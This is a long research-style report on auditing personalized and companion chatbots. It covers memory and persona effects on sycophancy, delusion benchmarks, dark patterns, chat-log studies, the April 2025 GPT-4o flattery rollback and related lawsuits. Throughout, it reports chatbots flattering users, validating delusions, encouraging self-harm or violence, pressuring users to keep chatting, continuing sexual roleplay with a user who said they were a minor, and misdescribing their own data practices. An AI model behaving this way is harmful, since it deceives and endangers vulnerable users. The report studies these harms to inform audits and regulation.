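To measure mirroring, Jain and colleagues had two models explain policies on 10 political topics, with and without each student's history. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views on a four-point scale. On average, having the history made no significant difference. But when the model could infer a student's politics, the student rated its explanations significantly closer to their own views, by a quarter to half a point, than when it could infer nothing. With GPT 4.1 Mini, 71 percent of students rated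 the model's guesses about their politics as at least somewhat accurate, compared with 45 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

A test account that asks only about recipes and homework would probably miss political mirroring. Auditors need accounts whose histories reveal the user's point of view, and they need to test agreement separately, since it rose even where mirroring did not. Jain and colleagues built their own profiles because they could not access the memory systems of commercial chatbots, so their figures don't describe any particular product.

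### Long conversations

Unrelated text alone made some models more agreeable, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jain suggests in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, an MIT EECS article about the study, that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested conversation length using chat logs from 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm after using chatbots. The logs came from an earlier Stanford study, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026). The researchers cut them into stretches of up to 20 messages. After each user message, the model being tested wrote a reply, and another model graded it for one of 16 behaviours. The researchers then discarded the reply and continued with the original conversation, so that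 every model received the same messages.

The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation. With 350 more messages, the model failed to discourage self-harm 41.1 percent of the time, up from 30.0 percent. Each additional 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 points and the rate of expressions of affection or a special bond by about 6. The added messages had no clear effect on sycophancy. The exact size of the self-harm effect is uncertain because the result comes from 40 stretches of conversation involving only 6 people, and not all of those stretches had 350 earlier messages to add.

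These results support the concern that safeguards weaken in long conversations, which is behind several of the new laws. They give less support to a time limit. A one-hour limit would stop most children from exchanging 350 messages in one sitting, but a child who reopened the same conversation every afternoon could reach that number within a week or two. If the app sends the earlier messages back to the model each time, the model receives the same long history. Limiting the length of a conversation would address the problem more directly and be just as easy to test.

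Length also mattered much less than the choice of model. In stretches where the original chatbot had endorsed a delusion, GPT-5.4 did so in 1.2 percent of its replies and Grok 4.20 in 62.3 percent. Moore and colleagues warn that a good score doesn't mean a model is clinically safe.

The replay method may underestimate how often real products give delusional replies. GPT-4o was the chatbot in most of the original conversations. When the researchers ran it again on the same messages, it gave delusional replies 50 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent in the logs. Some of this drop is expected, because the researchers chose the worst stretches of the conversations. The original app may also have used memory or instructions that the test left out.

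Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) measured this gap between model and product in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* by running the same 14 scenarios through the ChatGPT app and through the API, the interface developers use to send messages to a model. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the app. The difference was smaller for GPT-5, which showed more harmful behaviour in the app. One model tested through the API reversed its behaviour between two tests two months apart. An API test can therefore overstate or understate harmful behaviour in the product people use, and its results may soon be out of date.

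### Personas and system prompts

Tests of personas are rarer. For *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) wrote 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and put each one into the system prompt of 13 small open models. Each model first filled in a personality questionnaire about the character, which was used to score the character's agreeableness. It then responded to 4,950 opinions that ended with a question such as "Don't you agree?"

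In 9 of the 13 models, more agreeable characters agreed with the user more often. The correlation reached 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. However, most of the models agreed with the user less when playing a character than when answering as a plain assistant. Llama 3.1 8B's average score for agreeing with users was 0.36 out of 1 as a plain assistant and 0.05 when it played a character. An auditor who treated the presence of a persona as a warning sign would therefore have been wrong about most of these models, and would have done better to look at the character's temperament.

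The largest model showed the opposite pattern, with agreeable characters agreeing slightly less. It had 20 billion parameters, which is small for a commercial chatbot. Shah and colleagues also classified replies by matching keywords, which could miss agreement that a character expresses in an unusual way. The study is a reason to doubt simple rules about personas, but it doesn't show how a companion app's characters behave.

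System prompts can also change how a model uses its memories. Pulipaka and colleagues gave five models different instructions about the same stored facts. Telling the models to ignore memories unless strictly necessary reduced sycophancy but made them less useful. A prompt that told them to judge whether each memory was relevant, and never to treat the user's opinions as fact, struck a better balance. Two products with the same model, memories and settings could therefore behave differently if their system prompts differ.

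### From a changed answer to a harmed user

A changed answer harms someone only if the user believes it and acts on it, and the result is worse than it would otherwise have been. In MIST, the simulated user already holds the false belief. When memory leads the chatbot to repeat it, the user misses a chance to be corrected but doesn't pick up a new mistake. A biology student might lose a mark. Someone recovering from knee surgery who wrongly thinks a healthy knee bends only to 115 degrees might stop exercising too early, or might hear the right figure from a physiotherapist the next day.

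The grading adds some uncertainty too. In the tests by Jain, Moore, Pulipaka and their colleagues, a language model judged whether replies were sycophantic or harmful, and its judgments matched those of human graders only about four times in five. Large gaps between products are probably real despite this much error, but a difference of a few points may not be.

None of these tests tracked what happened to users. The trial by Kirk and colleagues did, and found that memory didn't change users' ratings of the chatbot. But it didn't check whether memory made the answers less accurate. Researchers could combine the two methods by turning on memory for a random half of users, recording the false beliefs all users mention, and testing a month later how many still hold them.

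## Audits and chat logs of products in use

A test of a bare model leaves out much of what users see in a finished product, such as sign-up questions, pop-ups and the menu of other characters. Researchers can study these features only by using the product themselves or obtaining other people's conversations with it.

### A catalogue of dark patterns

Joshi and colleagues set out to list the manipulative designs that could appear in chatbots. They started with published research and turned to products later. They collected the dark patterns that other researchers had named in websites, games and social networks, kept those that could apply to a chatbot, and worked out what each one might look like there. They then looked for examples in current products, using news reports, other studies and their own test chats, and sorted the 37 patterns into five groups. Here is one example from each group:

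- Data and memory exploitation: when a user asked about furniture for a feng shui room, ChatGPT and Claude asked for the room's dimensions, the furniture already in it and the budget.
- Informationally misleading design: Replika promises new users "a companion that truly cares".
- User autonomy compromised for engagement: Replika rewards people for logging in every day for a week.
- False social and emotional connection: Kindroid created social media accounts for its companions, and premium users can post on their behalf.
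- Incentivized and coercive monetization: Replika sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" that turned out to require a paid plan.

The catalogue shows which patterns are possible and, in many cases, that at least one product has had something similar. It doesn't show how often users meet them or how much harm they do. It includes showing ads to people at vulnerable moments, though Joshi and colleagues had no evidence that chatbot companies do this, and threatening to delete memories unless the user pays, which they had not seen a company do. It also includes hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, which companies generally try to reduce. Some of the examples may even help the user. One is a chatbot asking about the size of a room, as an interior designer would, and Joshi and colleagues accept that such questions can be helpful. The number of patterns a product has is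 therefore a poor measure of how dangerous it is.

A list that starts from older technology may also miss patterns that are new to chatbots. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues looked for patterns in chatbot use instead for *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*. They read the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, interviewed people in romantic relationships with chatbots, and held test conversations with Character.AI characters. They describe seven patterns, mostly in the generated text. In one, the chatbot starts an argument, for example by accusing the user of not really loving it. One user noticed that arguments quickly used up the free messages, after which they had to pay to keep chatting. A tester who looked only at the settings and prices would have recorded an ordinary message limit. Hiniker and colleagues don't report how common any of the seven patterns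 is.

### How a test-account audit works

Researchers who want counts need a fixed procedure. Rauh and colleagues followed most of the usual steps when they audited five companion apps in November 2025:

1. Choose the products. The researchers listed more than 130 apps, kept those that simulate relationships and let users customize the character, and picked the five with the most users.
2. Create the profiles. They opened new accounts on factory-reset phones, so that no earlier activity could influence the app. The accounts belonged to a man who wanted to talk to female characters.
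3. Follow a script. One researcher signed up and made a character, then went through every menu and sent a few messages, and finally bought a subscription, tried the paid features and cancelled.
4. Repeat the script. Several runs with each profile let an auditor separate real differences from chance. Rauh and colleagues went through each app only once, so they treat the characters' replies as single observations.
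5. Code the recordings. Two researchers independently went through most of each app's recordings with a list of questions, such as whether the app hid or delayed information about prices.
6. Compare the coders. The two then met to match their labels and discuss the differences.

The coders disagreed about 6 percent of the labels on average, and about 12 percent in a catch-all category for patterns the questions didn't cover. Most disagreements were about degree, such as when an advertisement for a subscription becomes manipulative.

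Percentages like these can flatter an audit, because coders who rarely flag anything will agree most of the time by luck. Many researchers therefore report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each coder flags 10 percent of screens at random, they will agree on 82 percent of all screens (0.9² + 0.1²). Coders who flag at that rate and agree on 91 percent of screens have a kappa of only 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

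Some of the counts from the audit were:

| App | Misleading or missing information | Manipulative choices | Character presented as human | Objectification and erotica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 19 | 2 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 18 | 24 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 25 | 2 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 58 | 4 |
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 51 | 0 |

Which app looks worst depends on the harm being considered. Linky had the fewest human-like features and by far the most erotica, while Replika had almost three times as many human-like features and no erotica. A regulator worried about emotional dependence would therefore investigate a different company from one worried about sexual content. The counts also depend on the app's size, since an app with more screens has more places for a pattern to appear.

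All five apps had at least one default setting that took up the user's time, cost them money or reduced their privacy, such as notifications turned on or a public profile. This result supports a general rule about defaults, but it doesn't help a regulator decide which app to investigate first, because all five failed this item.

Rauh and colleagues also compared their findings with 13,984 reviews from the Google Play store. For each app and each behaviour, they retrieved the 20 reviews closest in wording to a description of the behaviour and counted how many described that behaviour. The differences between apps were roughly the same in the reviews as in the audit. This suggests that the auditors recorded things ordinary users also notice, but complaints about pricing or a robotic voice don't measure harm.

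### Testing as a teenager

The new laws mostly protect children, so auditors will want to run the same scripts with teenage profiles. Researchers have already tested teen accounts on social media, but much of the public evidence on chatbots comes from users. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, quotes a user who told a character during a roleplay that they were underage. The character continued with sexual language and unwanted touching. Hiniker and colleagues found that romantic companions urged users to stay. When one user mentioned a 9 o'clock curfew, the companion replied, "Nah, just a few more minutes won't hurt."

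These reports show that such replies happen, but not how often, or whether the product had any reason to treat the user as a child before the user mentioned their age. An audit could test the effects of sign-up age and age mentioned in the chat separately, using four kinds of account. Two would sign up as adults and two as 14-year-olds, and one of each pair would also mention being 14 during the chat. If only the sign-up age changed the replies, a child who had lied about their age at sign-up would get no added protection by giving their real age later.

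Adults would have to play the teenagers, since no audit should expose a real child to sexual roleplay. They may not write like teenagers, which could skew the results if a product estimates age from how a person writes. An audit that records only violations would also not show what minors lose when products restrict their access. Some users in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* supported better protection for minors but objected to sudden, total restrictions, because many teenagers use these apps for comfort and creative writing.

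### Why rankings are hard to audit

An auditor can test a ranking by changing one detail about the user and checking whether the order changes. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) describes an experiment in which Wang and colleagues did this with names. GPT was more likely to recommend *Black Panther* to people with names associated with Black Americans, and *Little Women* to people with names associated with women. The experiment shows that names affect the recommendations, but not whether someone wrote a rule about names or the model learned the association from its training data.

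The same approach works for products and for the web sources that a chatbot cites. The auditor asks one question many times from matched accounts and counts which brand or site comes first. Working out the rule behind the order is much harder. Suppose a shopping assistant scores each product like this:

score = a × relevance + b × popularity + c × payment

If popular brands also pay the most, an outsider can't tell whether popularity or payment has more influence on the ranking, because either would put the same brands on top. Nobody outside the company can switch off the payments to see what changes, as an auditor can with a notification setting. The auditor also sees only the products that made the list, not the ones that were left out.

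A skewed recommendation can occur without a commercial deal. Joshi and colleagues cite research by Liang and colleagues suggesting that training on human feedback can lead models to praise products even when the models have negative information about those products. Labelled advertisements, which OpenAI has announced for free versions of ChatGPT, are easier to count. But a paid recommendation without a label looks the same as an unpaid one, so regulators will have to ask for the contracts to find out about payments.

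Linky, HiWaifu and Paradot show how much use each character gets, and they reward people who create popular ones. If the most-used characters come first in an app's menu, an auditor can't conclude from that alone that the app ranks by popularity, because appearing on the first screen also increases a character's use. To separate the two effects, the auditor could create several new characters with the same description and track where the app places them.

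Auditors can't rely on a chatbot's own account of how it works. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026) asked older and newer chatbots from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek five questions about user safety and privacy. GPT-4o answered that OpenAI trains on conversations only if users opt in, while GPT-5 answered that it may do so unless they opt out. The paper acknowledges that chatbots are not designed to give verified information about their own systems. A tester could have checked the training setting in a minute, but could not check a ranking this way because there is no setting for it.

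### Chat logs from people who were harmed

Test accounts show what a new user experiences. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, by researchers at Stanford and several other institutions, examines much more extensive use. Nineteen people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot, or their relatives, provided 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations. The researchers found them through a survey, a support group and journalists. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o.

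The researchers defined 28 things a user or chatbot might do, such as claiming that the chatbot has feelings, and had a Gemini model label every message. They checked 560 messages by hand. The model's labels matched those of the majority of human coders 77.9 percent of the time, for a kappa of 0.57, close to the humans' agreement with one another (0.61). The model was less reliable on some rare and serious messages. The researchers confirmed only 82 of the 133 messages it flagged as expressing violent thoughts, so a regulator who relied on the automatic count would have overstated the problem by more than half.

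According to the Stanford researchers' summary, the chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70 percent of their messages. The researchers define sycophancy broadly, including restating what the user has said, which good therapists and teachers also do. The chatbots did this in 36.3 percent of their messages. More worryingly, they attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 percent. One chatbot told a user that their insight was the kind of thing that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP".

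The chatbots also responded inconsistently to suicidal and violent thoughts. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 percent of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9 percent. When users expressed violent thoughts towards others, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in 33.3 percent of cases and discouraged them in 16.7 percent. These percentages come from 69 suicidal and 82 violent messages, so they don't give a precise rate for chatbots in general.

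Conversations went on for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether it came from the user or the chatbot. However, the analysis adjusted for how far through the conversation each message came, so it largely compares long conversations with short ones. The researchers acknowledge that romance may have made the conversations longer, but also that people may have needed a long conversation to get to romance.

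The logs also show a problem with rules about memory. Several people developed rituals for carrying "their" chatbot from one conversation to the next. One asked the chatbot for a message to preserve its personality, then pasted it into several new conversations, revising it along the way. Turning off the memory setting would not have stopped this, because the user was supplying the memory. The researchers labelled messages but did not compare settings, so the study can't show whether people with memory switched on fared worse.

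### What users blame

In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched Reddit for posts and comments about being addicted to or hooked on chatbots. Three coders read 794 of them. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for several coders, was 0.69. It rose to 0.78 after they decided to keep only entries in which people described their own addiction, which left 334.

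Shen and colleagues sorted most of the entries into three types. In 125 entries, people had become absorbed in fictional worlds and characters. In 86, they were attached to a chatbot as if it were a real friend or partner, and in 13 they couldn't stop asking questions. Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55 percent described chatbots dominating the person's thoughts and 32 percent described conflict with work, school or other parts of life. The users described these symptoms themselves, and nobody diagnosed the users.

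The design features that Shen and colleagues link to the three types are:

| Feature | Entries | Type of addiction |
|---|---|---|
| Customizing characters and scenarios | 22 | Fictional worlds |
| Agreeableness | 13 | Companions |
| Emotional manipulation through human-like design | 11 | Companions |
| Several chats at once | 6 | Fictional worlds |
| Instant answers | 2 | Endless questions |

This list includes neither memory nor notifications, although Shen and colleagues suggest that memory could strengthen a user's sense of being understood. Lawmakers have chosen defaults for both features, which these users seldom singled out. But users may be poor judges of what hooked them. A person who remembers that a character was sweet to them may not remember that a notification prompted them to open the app.

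Some complaints concern what an auditor could easily record. When users tried to delete their Character.AI accounts, a pop-up warned that they would lose "the love that we shared", which one user called manipulative. Another user fell in love with a character named "Clingy GF" after Character.AI recommended it, which is a reason to care about rankings even when their rules are unknown.

The mix of types also matters for the law. Bans on a chatbot claiming to love the user are aimed mainly at the second type. They would probably do less for people who spend all day writing adventures for a cast of characters, as the larger group in this sample roughly did. A daily time limit would affect both groups, though some people in the sample had already deleted the app and reinstalled it.

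### The missing comparison group

The chat logs and the Reddit posts all come from people who had a bad experience. Every one of the 19 people in the Stanford study saw a chatbot misrepresent its abilities or claim to be sentient. Seeing this would be a serious warning sign if only 1 in 20 unharmed heavy users had seen it too, but almost useless for predicting who is at risk if 19 in 20 had. The study has no logs from unharmed users, so its data can't show how common the experience is among them.

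A sample of harmed people can suggest how often a warning sign appears among people who are harmed (its sensitivity), but not how often it is absent among people who aren't (its specificity). Even the sensitivity is doubtful here. The Stanford researchers kept only logs that showed evidence of delusions. Shen and colleagues searched for words such as "addiction" and "dependence", so they were unlikely to find people who chat for three hours a day and are happy. People who still believe that a chatbot helped them discover faster-than-light travel probably don't volunteer for a study of harm either.

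Epidemiologists address this problem with case-control studies, which compare people who were harmed with similar people who weren't. Suppose researchers collect logs from 100 harmed users, of whom 80 had memory on, and from 100 unharmed users who chatted about as much, of whom 75 had it on. The odds of having memory on are 80 to 20 in the first group and 75 to 25 in the second, so the odds ratio is 4 ÷ 3, or about 1.3, and memory barely distinguishes the groups. If only 40 of the unharmed users had memory on, the ratio would be 6, and memory would be a useful warning sign even if it didn't cause the harm.

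Such a study looks feasible. The 85 histories that Hiniker and colleagues collected show that teenagers and young adults will share complete ChatGPT records, and another group has obtained records from more than a thousand people. Its researchers would have to ask every participant the same questions about harm, record their settings at the time, and match people on how much they used the chatbot, because heavy users have more opportunities to see almost any kind of reply.

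### What ChatGPT saved, and who could see it

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) uses that larger collection to audit ChatGPT's memory. In February 2026, paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated the files that ChatGPT users can download with their conversation history. After removing people with very short histories, Zaman and Hoque had 179,057 conversations from 1,057 users. For 766 of these users, the files also contained the individual notes that ChatGPT had saved to memory, 7,051 in all.

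For each note, the researchers searched the user's preceding message for a request such as "remember this" in English, Portuguese, Hindi or Urdu, allowing for typing errors. ChatGPT had saved 95.36 percent of the notes without an explicit request. The true share may be somewhat lower because the search could miss indirect requests, such as "from now on, call me Ana", but even a large correction would leave most of the notes unrequested. OpenAI has described this older memory system as relying mostly on strong cues from the user, which is hard to reconcile with the audit unless a passing remark counts as a strong cue.

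Zaman and Hoque also argue that memory makes health information riskier by turning a temporary complaint into a lasting fact about the person. This is plausible from their examples, such as a note that a user has a persistent dry cough and a low fever in the evenings, but their numbers support it less. They rated 3.62 percent of conversations and 3.63 percent of memory notes as high or extreme privacy risks. Symptoms and stigmatized conditions also made up a smaller share of the health information in memory than in the conversations. The stronger concern is that memory gathers scattered facts in one place, where a person's age, town and diagnosis together could identify them.

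The audit might be impossible to repeat on the current product. Zaman and Hoque report that by September 2026, ChatGPT had switched to a memory summary that hid the individual notes by default, and the downloaded files no longer seemed to include them. The researchers also looked for similar records in their own data from Claude and Gemini and found none, so they could not compare the three companies.

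A regulator who relies on visible features therefore depends partly on what the company decides to show. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the change, since a summary is easier to read than hundreds of notes. Whatever the reason, outside auditors can still run a planted-fact test, but they can't count what ChatGPT has saved about a thousand people. A law could preserve this kind of audit by requiring companies to include stored memories, and any profile built from them, in the files that users download.

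### Can auditors find harm without the users?

Cha's paper, published in August 2026, makes a more general objection to outside audits. Cha argues that most assume researchers can define harm without observing real use, that members of a demographic group experience harm in the same way, and that harm doesn't change over time. None of these assumptions is safe once a chatbot adapts to each person. A user might enjoy getting recipes from their own culture at first but later feel that the chatbot is stereotyping them. A tester with a new account would see a recipe but not the user's change of view. Cha wants products to let users report what is harming them as it happens, and to keep asking as their views change.

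Part of this argument has good support. Jain and colleagues found that some models excused a user's bad behaviour much more often when given a profile of that user, which a test without any history would have missed. Kirk and colleagues found that a warm chatbot changed people's beliefs about AI consciousness after a month but not after a single session.

But Jain and colleagues measured the extra agreement without asking users whether it had harmed them. They needed realistic histories for this, which testers can borrow or invent. Rauh and colleagues used brand-new accounts to find defaults and pop-ups that work against the user. These results contradict the claim in Cha's title that identifying harm in personalized systems *requires* auditing with users at the level of the interaction. The evidence does support the more modest claim in the body of the paper, that existing audits can miss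 harms that emerge through use.

Cha also limits the argument to harms that people can recognize and report, which excludes many of the harms that worry regulators. In the goodbye experiments, the message that kept people longest was one they didn't particularly resent. Someone with a delusion may feel that only the chatbot understands them. Users can't object to a memory they don't know about. Cha mentions suicide as a harm that emerges over long conversations and that standard audits may not detect, but a system that relies on user reports could easily miss it too.

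User reports are most useful when a chatbot's words are ambiguous and whether they did harm depends on the user's reaction. A researcher would struggle to write a scoring guide for such cases. But asking thousands of people how they feel would be a slow way to check a notification default, which one tester can see on a screen.

Cha warns that constantly explaining what is harmful would take users' time and reduce their privacy, and that people from minority groups would bear more of the burden. Donated chat logs require less work from users but reveal a lot about them. Zaman and Hoque found personal health information in 21 percent of the conversations they examined. They removed names and other identifying details automatically and ran the analysis offline with an open-weight model, so that the conversations didn't go to another AI company. The support group that helped the Stanford researchers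 removed identifying details before passing on its members' logs. A regulator who wanted to audit real conversations on a large scale would need at least these protections, and would have to decide whether to collect children's conversations at all.

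## What incidents and company records show that the interface does not

Test accounts and donated chats record what a product did, but they seldom show why, and they can easily miss a change that lasts only a few days. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users so much that the company began withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI's reports on the episode describe training signals, test results and staff doubts that nobody could have found in the app.

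### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, a set of *reward signals* scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The signals measure several things, including whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The model's manner depends on how much weight each signal gets.

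OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed how the model used memory, and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80 percent of the total, the honest reply scores higher, at 0.76 to 0.58. If it counts for only 40 percent, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

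OpenAI ran its usual checks before the launch. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, as did an A/B test that measured ratings and usage among a small number of users who tried the new version. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide, and none of them tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good results and decided to launch.

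The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. Users soon complained. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger. ChatGPT wrote them. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

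An auditor who filled in a checklist of settings, notifications and defaults on April 23 would probably have given the same answers on April 26. OpenAI's accounts mention no new controls. The model's use of memory did change, but the memory switch would have given an auditor no reason to suspect it.

Sampling the model's replies would have worked much better. Suppose a chatbot wrongly takes the user's side in 20 percent of test conversations before an update and in 50 percent afterwards. A tester who ran the same 50 conversations every day would see the count jump from about 10 to about 25, which would rarely happen by chance. But the tester would need a baseline from before the update and would have to be testing that weekend. The audits that California's SB 1119 requires every two years would be very unlikely to catch such a short episode.

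The episode shows that a risky behaviour can increase while the visible features stay the same. OpenAI did not report measuring any harm to users from the update, so we cannot tell from the episode how many people were worse off. The role of memory is also unclear. OpenAI wrote that memory sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy. Later tests by Bensal, Jain and their colleagues did find large increases in several models.

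### What the lawsuits blame

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, according to Law Commentary's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen’s Suicide*. This was two weeks before the update, so it cannot have contributed. His parents blame the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in May 2024. They allege that the company knew it was dangerous to launch, without safeguards, a chatbot that remembered past interactions, mimicked empathy and offered sycophantic validation, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide* (2025).

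Seven more suits followed in November 2025, four of them over deaths. The plaintiffs' petition to coordinate the eight cases, which accompanies the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), names five features that they say made users dependent:

- persistent memory that stored intimate details
- human-like mannerisms that conveyed empathy
- heightened sycophancy
- an insistence on continuing the conversation
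- availability at any hour

A tester could check memory and availability by looking at the product, but almost every chatbot is available at any hour, so availability doesn't help separate dangerous products from safe ones. To check the other three features, the tester would have to sample conversations. The list omits notifications and opaque ranking.

This list is weaker evidence than it may seem, because lawyers have a reason to blame features. Product liability law requires a defect in a product, and a company sued over its chatbot's words can argue that they are protected speech. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a legal guide, describes courts asking whether particular features work like the warnings, defaults and safeguards that this area of law already covers. A family that blamed the whole relationship with the chatbot would still need to name particular features in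 its suit.

Some later suits concern harms that no feature checklist would cover. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). An auditor who checked a chatbot's memory, notifications and persona settings would learn very little about whether it gives dangerous medical advice.

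### Where the facts come from

Most of what the public knows about the Raine case comes from Adam's conversations with ChatGPT. According to Fortune (2025), he mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, about six times as often. A chatbot also mentions suicide when it recommends a suicide hotline, so only the text of the replies can show which helped and which did harm. In one reply that the family cites, ChatGPT told Adam that his brother had met only the version of him that he let others see, and said of itself, "I've seen it all".

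Fortune reports that OpenAI's own systems found 377 messages with self-harm content. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, the system allegedly flagged them as the conversations happened, some with more than 90 percent confidence. If the allegation is right, ChatGPT kept replying after OpenAI's software had flagged self-harm content. Users don't see these flags, so a tester who got the same replies couldn't tell whether the software had missed the messages or the company had failed to act on its warnings. These problems need different fixes.

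The plaintiffs' claims about what OpenAI's leaders knew are still allegations. The lawyers in the November suits said the company released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). They will need company documents to prove this, and in their petition they expect terabytes of electronic records and depositions of at least 20 company staff.

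### How the cases stand

None of these cases appears to have produced a verdict on whether a chatbot caused a death.

| Case | What happened | What the plaintiffs blame | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | A 14-year-old died by suicide | The app's design and the emotional relationship it encouraged | Apparently settled in January 2026 |
| Raine v. OpenAI | A 16-year-old died by suicide | Memory, imitated empathy, sycophancy | Coordinated with other cases; lead lawyers approved in August 2026 |
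| Seven suits against OpenAI, November 2025 | Four people died by suicide; three reported delusions or other psychological harm | The five features in the petition | Same as Raine |
| Two suits over the deaths of Stein-Erik Soelberg and Suzanne Adams | Soelberg killed Adams, his mother, and then himself | Validation of his belief that she was spying on him | One coordinated with Raine; one going ahead in federal court |
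| Eight state suits against OpenAI | State officials allege harm to the public, especially children | False claims of safety, sycophancy, imitated emotion, use of children's data | Filed in October 2026 |

The first case, Garcia, began in 2024. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, argued that the family was suing over protected speech, that product liability law does not apply to a service or to ideas, and that it had no legal duty to the user. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) reproduces these arguments. The judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the free-speech defence at that stage. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) notes that the court treated the app as a product. The court was deciding only whether the claims could proceed, so it did not find that the app was defective or that a defect caused the user's death.

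In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle suits over injuries to young users, including two teenagers' suicides (Law360, *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*). Garcia's case seems to be among them, although her lawyers at Tech Justice Law still listed it as active in February. Character.AI had already barred minors from open-ended chats in November 2025 (Psychiatric Times, 2026). Settlements usually leave the cause of the injuries undecided, and they can keep company records out of public view.

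The Raines opposed coordination, but a judge approved it for 12 ChatGPT cases in February 2026 and paused them until another judge could take over. That judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' legal team in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In April, a federal judge had refused to dismiss or pause the separate suit by Soelberg's estate, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

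OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. In a November 2025 court filing, the company blamed his misuse of the product, said he had been at risk before he used it, and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI had already announced parental controls and said its newer GPT-5 model was less sycophantic. In a separate suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

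The state suits depend even more on internal records. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. Some of the evidence is public, such as the app's age rating of 12 or 13 and over. The states also rely on whistleblowers and OpenAI's own admissions to try to show that the company knew about the dangers.

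### What a single case can establish

Doctors publish case reports when a patient has an unexpected reaction to a drug. One report can show that a reaction is possible and suggest how it happened, so researchers have a hypothesis to test. A complete chat history can do the same for harm involving a chatbot. Suppose it shows that a user confided in the chatbot one evening, and that the next day the chatbot used what he had said as a reason not to talk to his family. Investigators would then have a plausible explanation of how the chatbot's memory could lead to harm.

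It can be hard to tell which feature produced a reply. When ChatGPT told Adam Raine that it had "seen it all", it may have drawn on stored memories or on earlier messages in the same conversation, or it may have produced a phrase it would have used with anyone. To find out, investigators would need the record of what the software added to the model's prompt at that moment, which the company may have kept and the family can't see. ChatGPT's memory also changed in April 2025, the month he died, when it began drawing broadly on past chats, so his parents' complaint must mostly concern the older system of saved notes.

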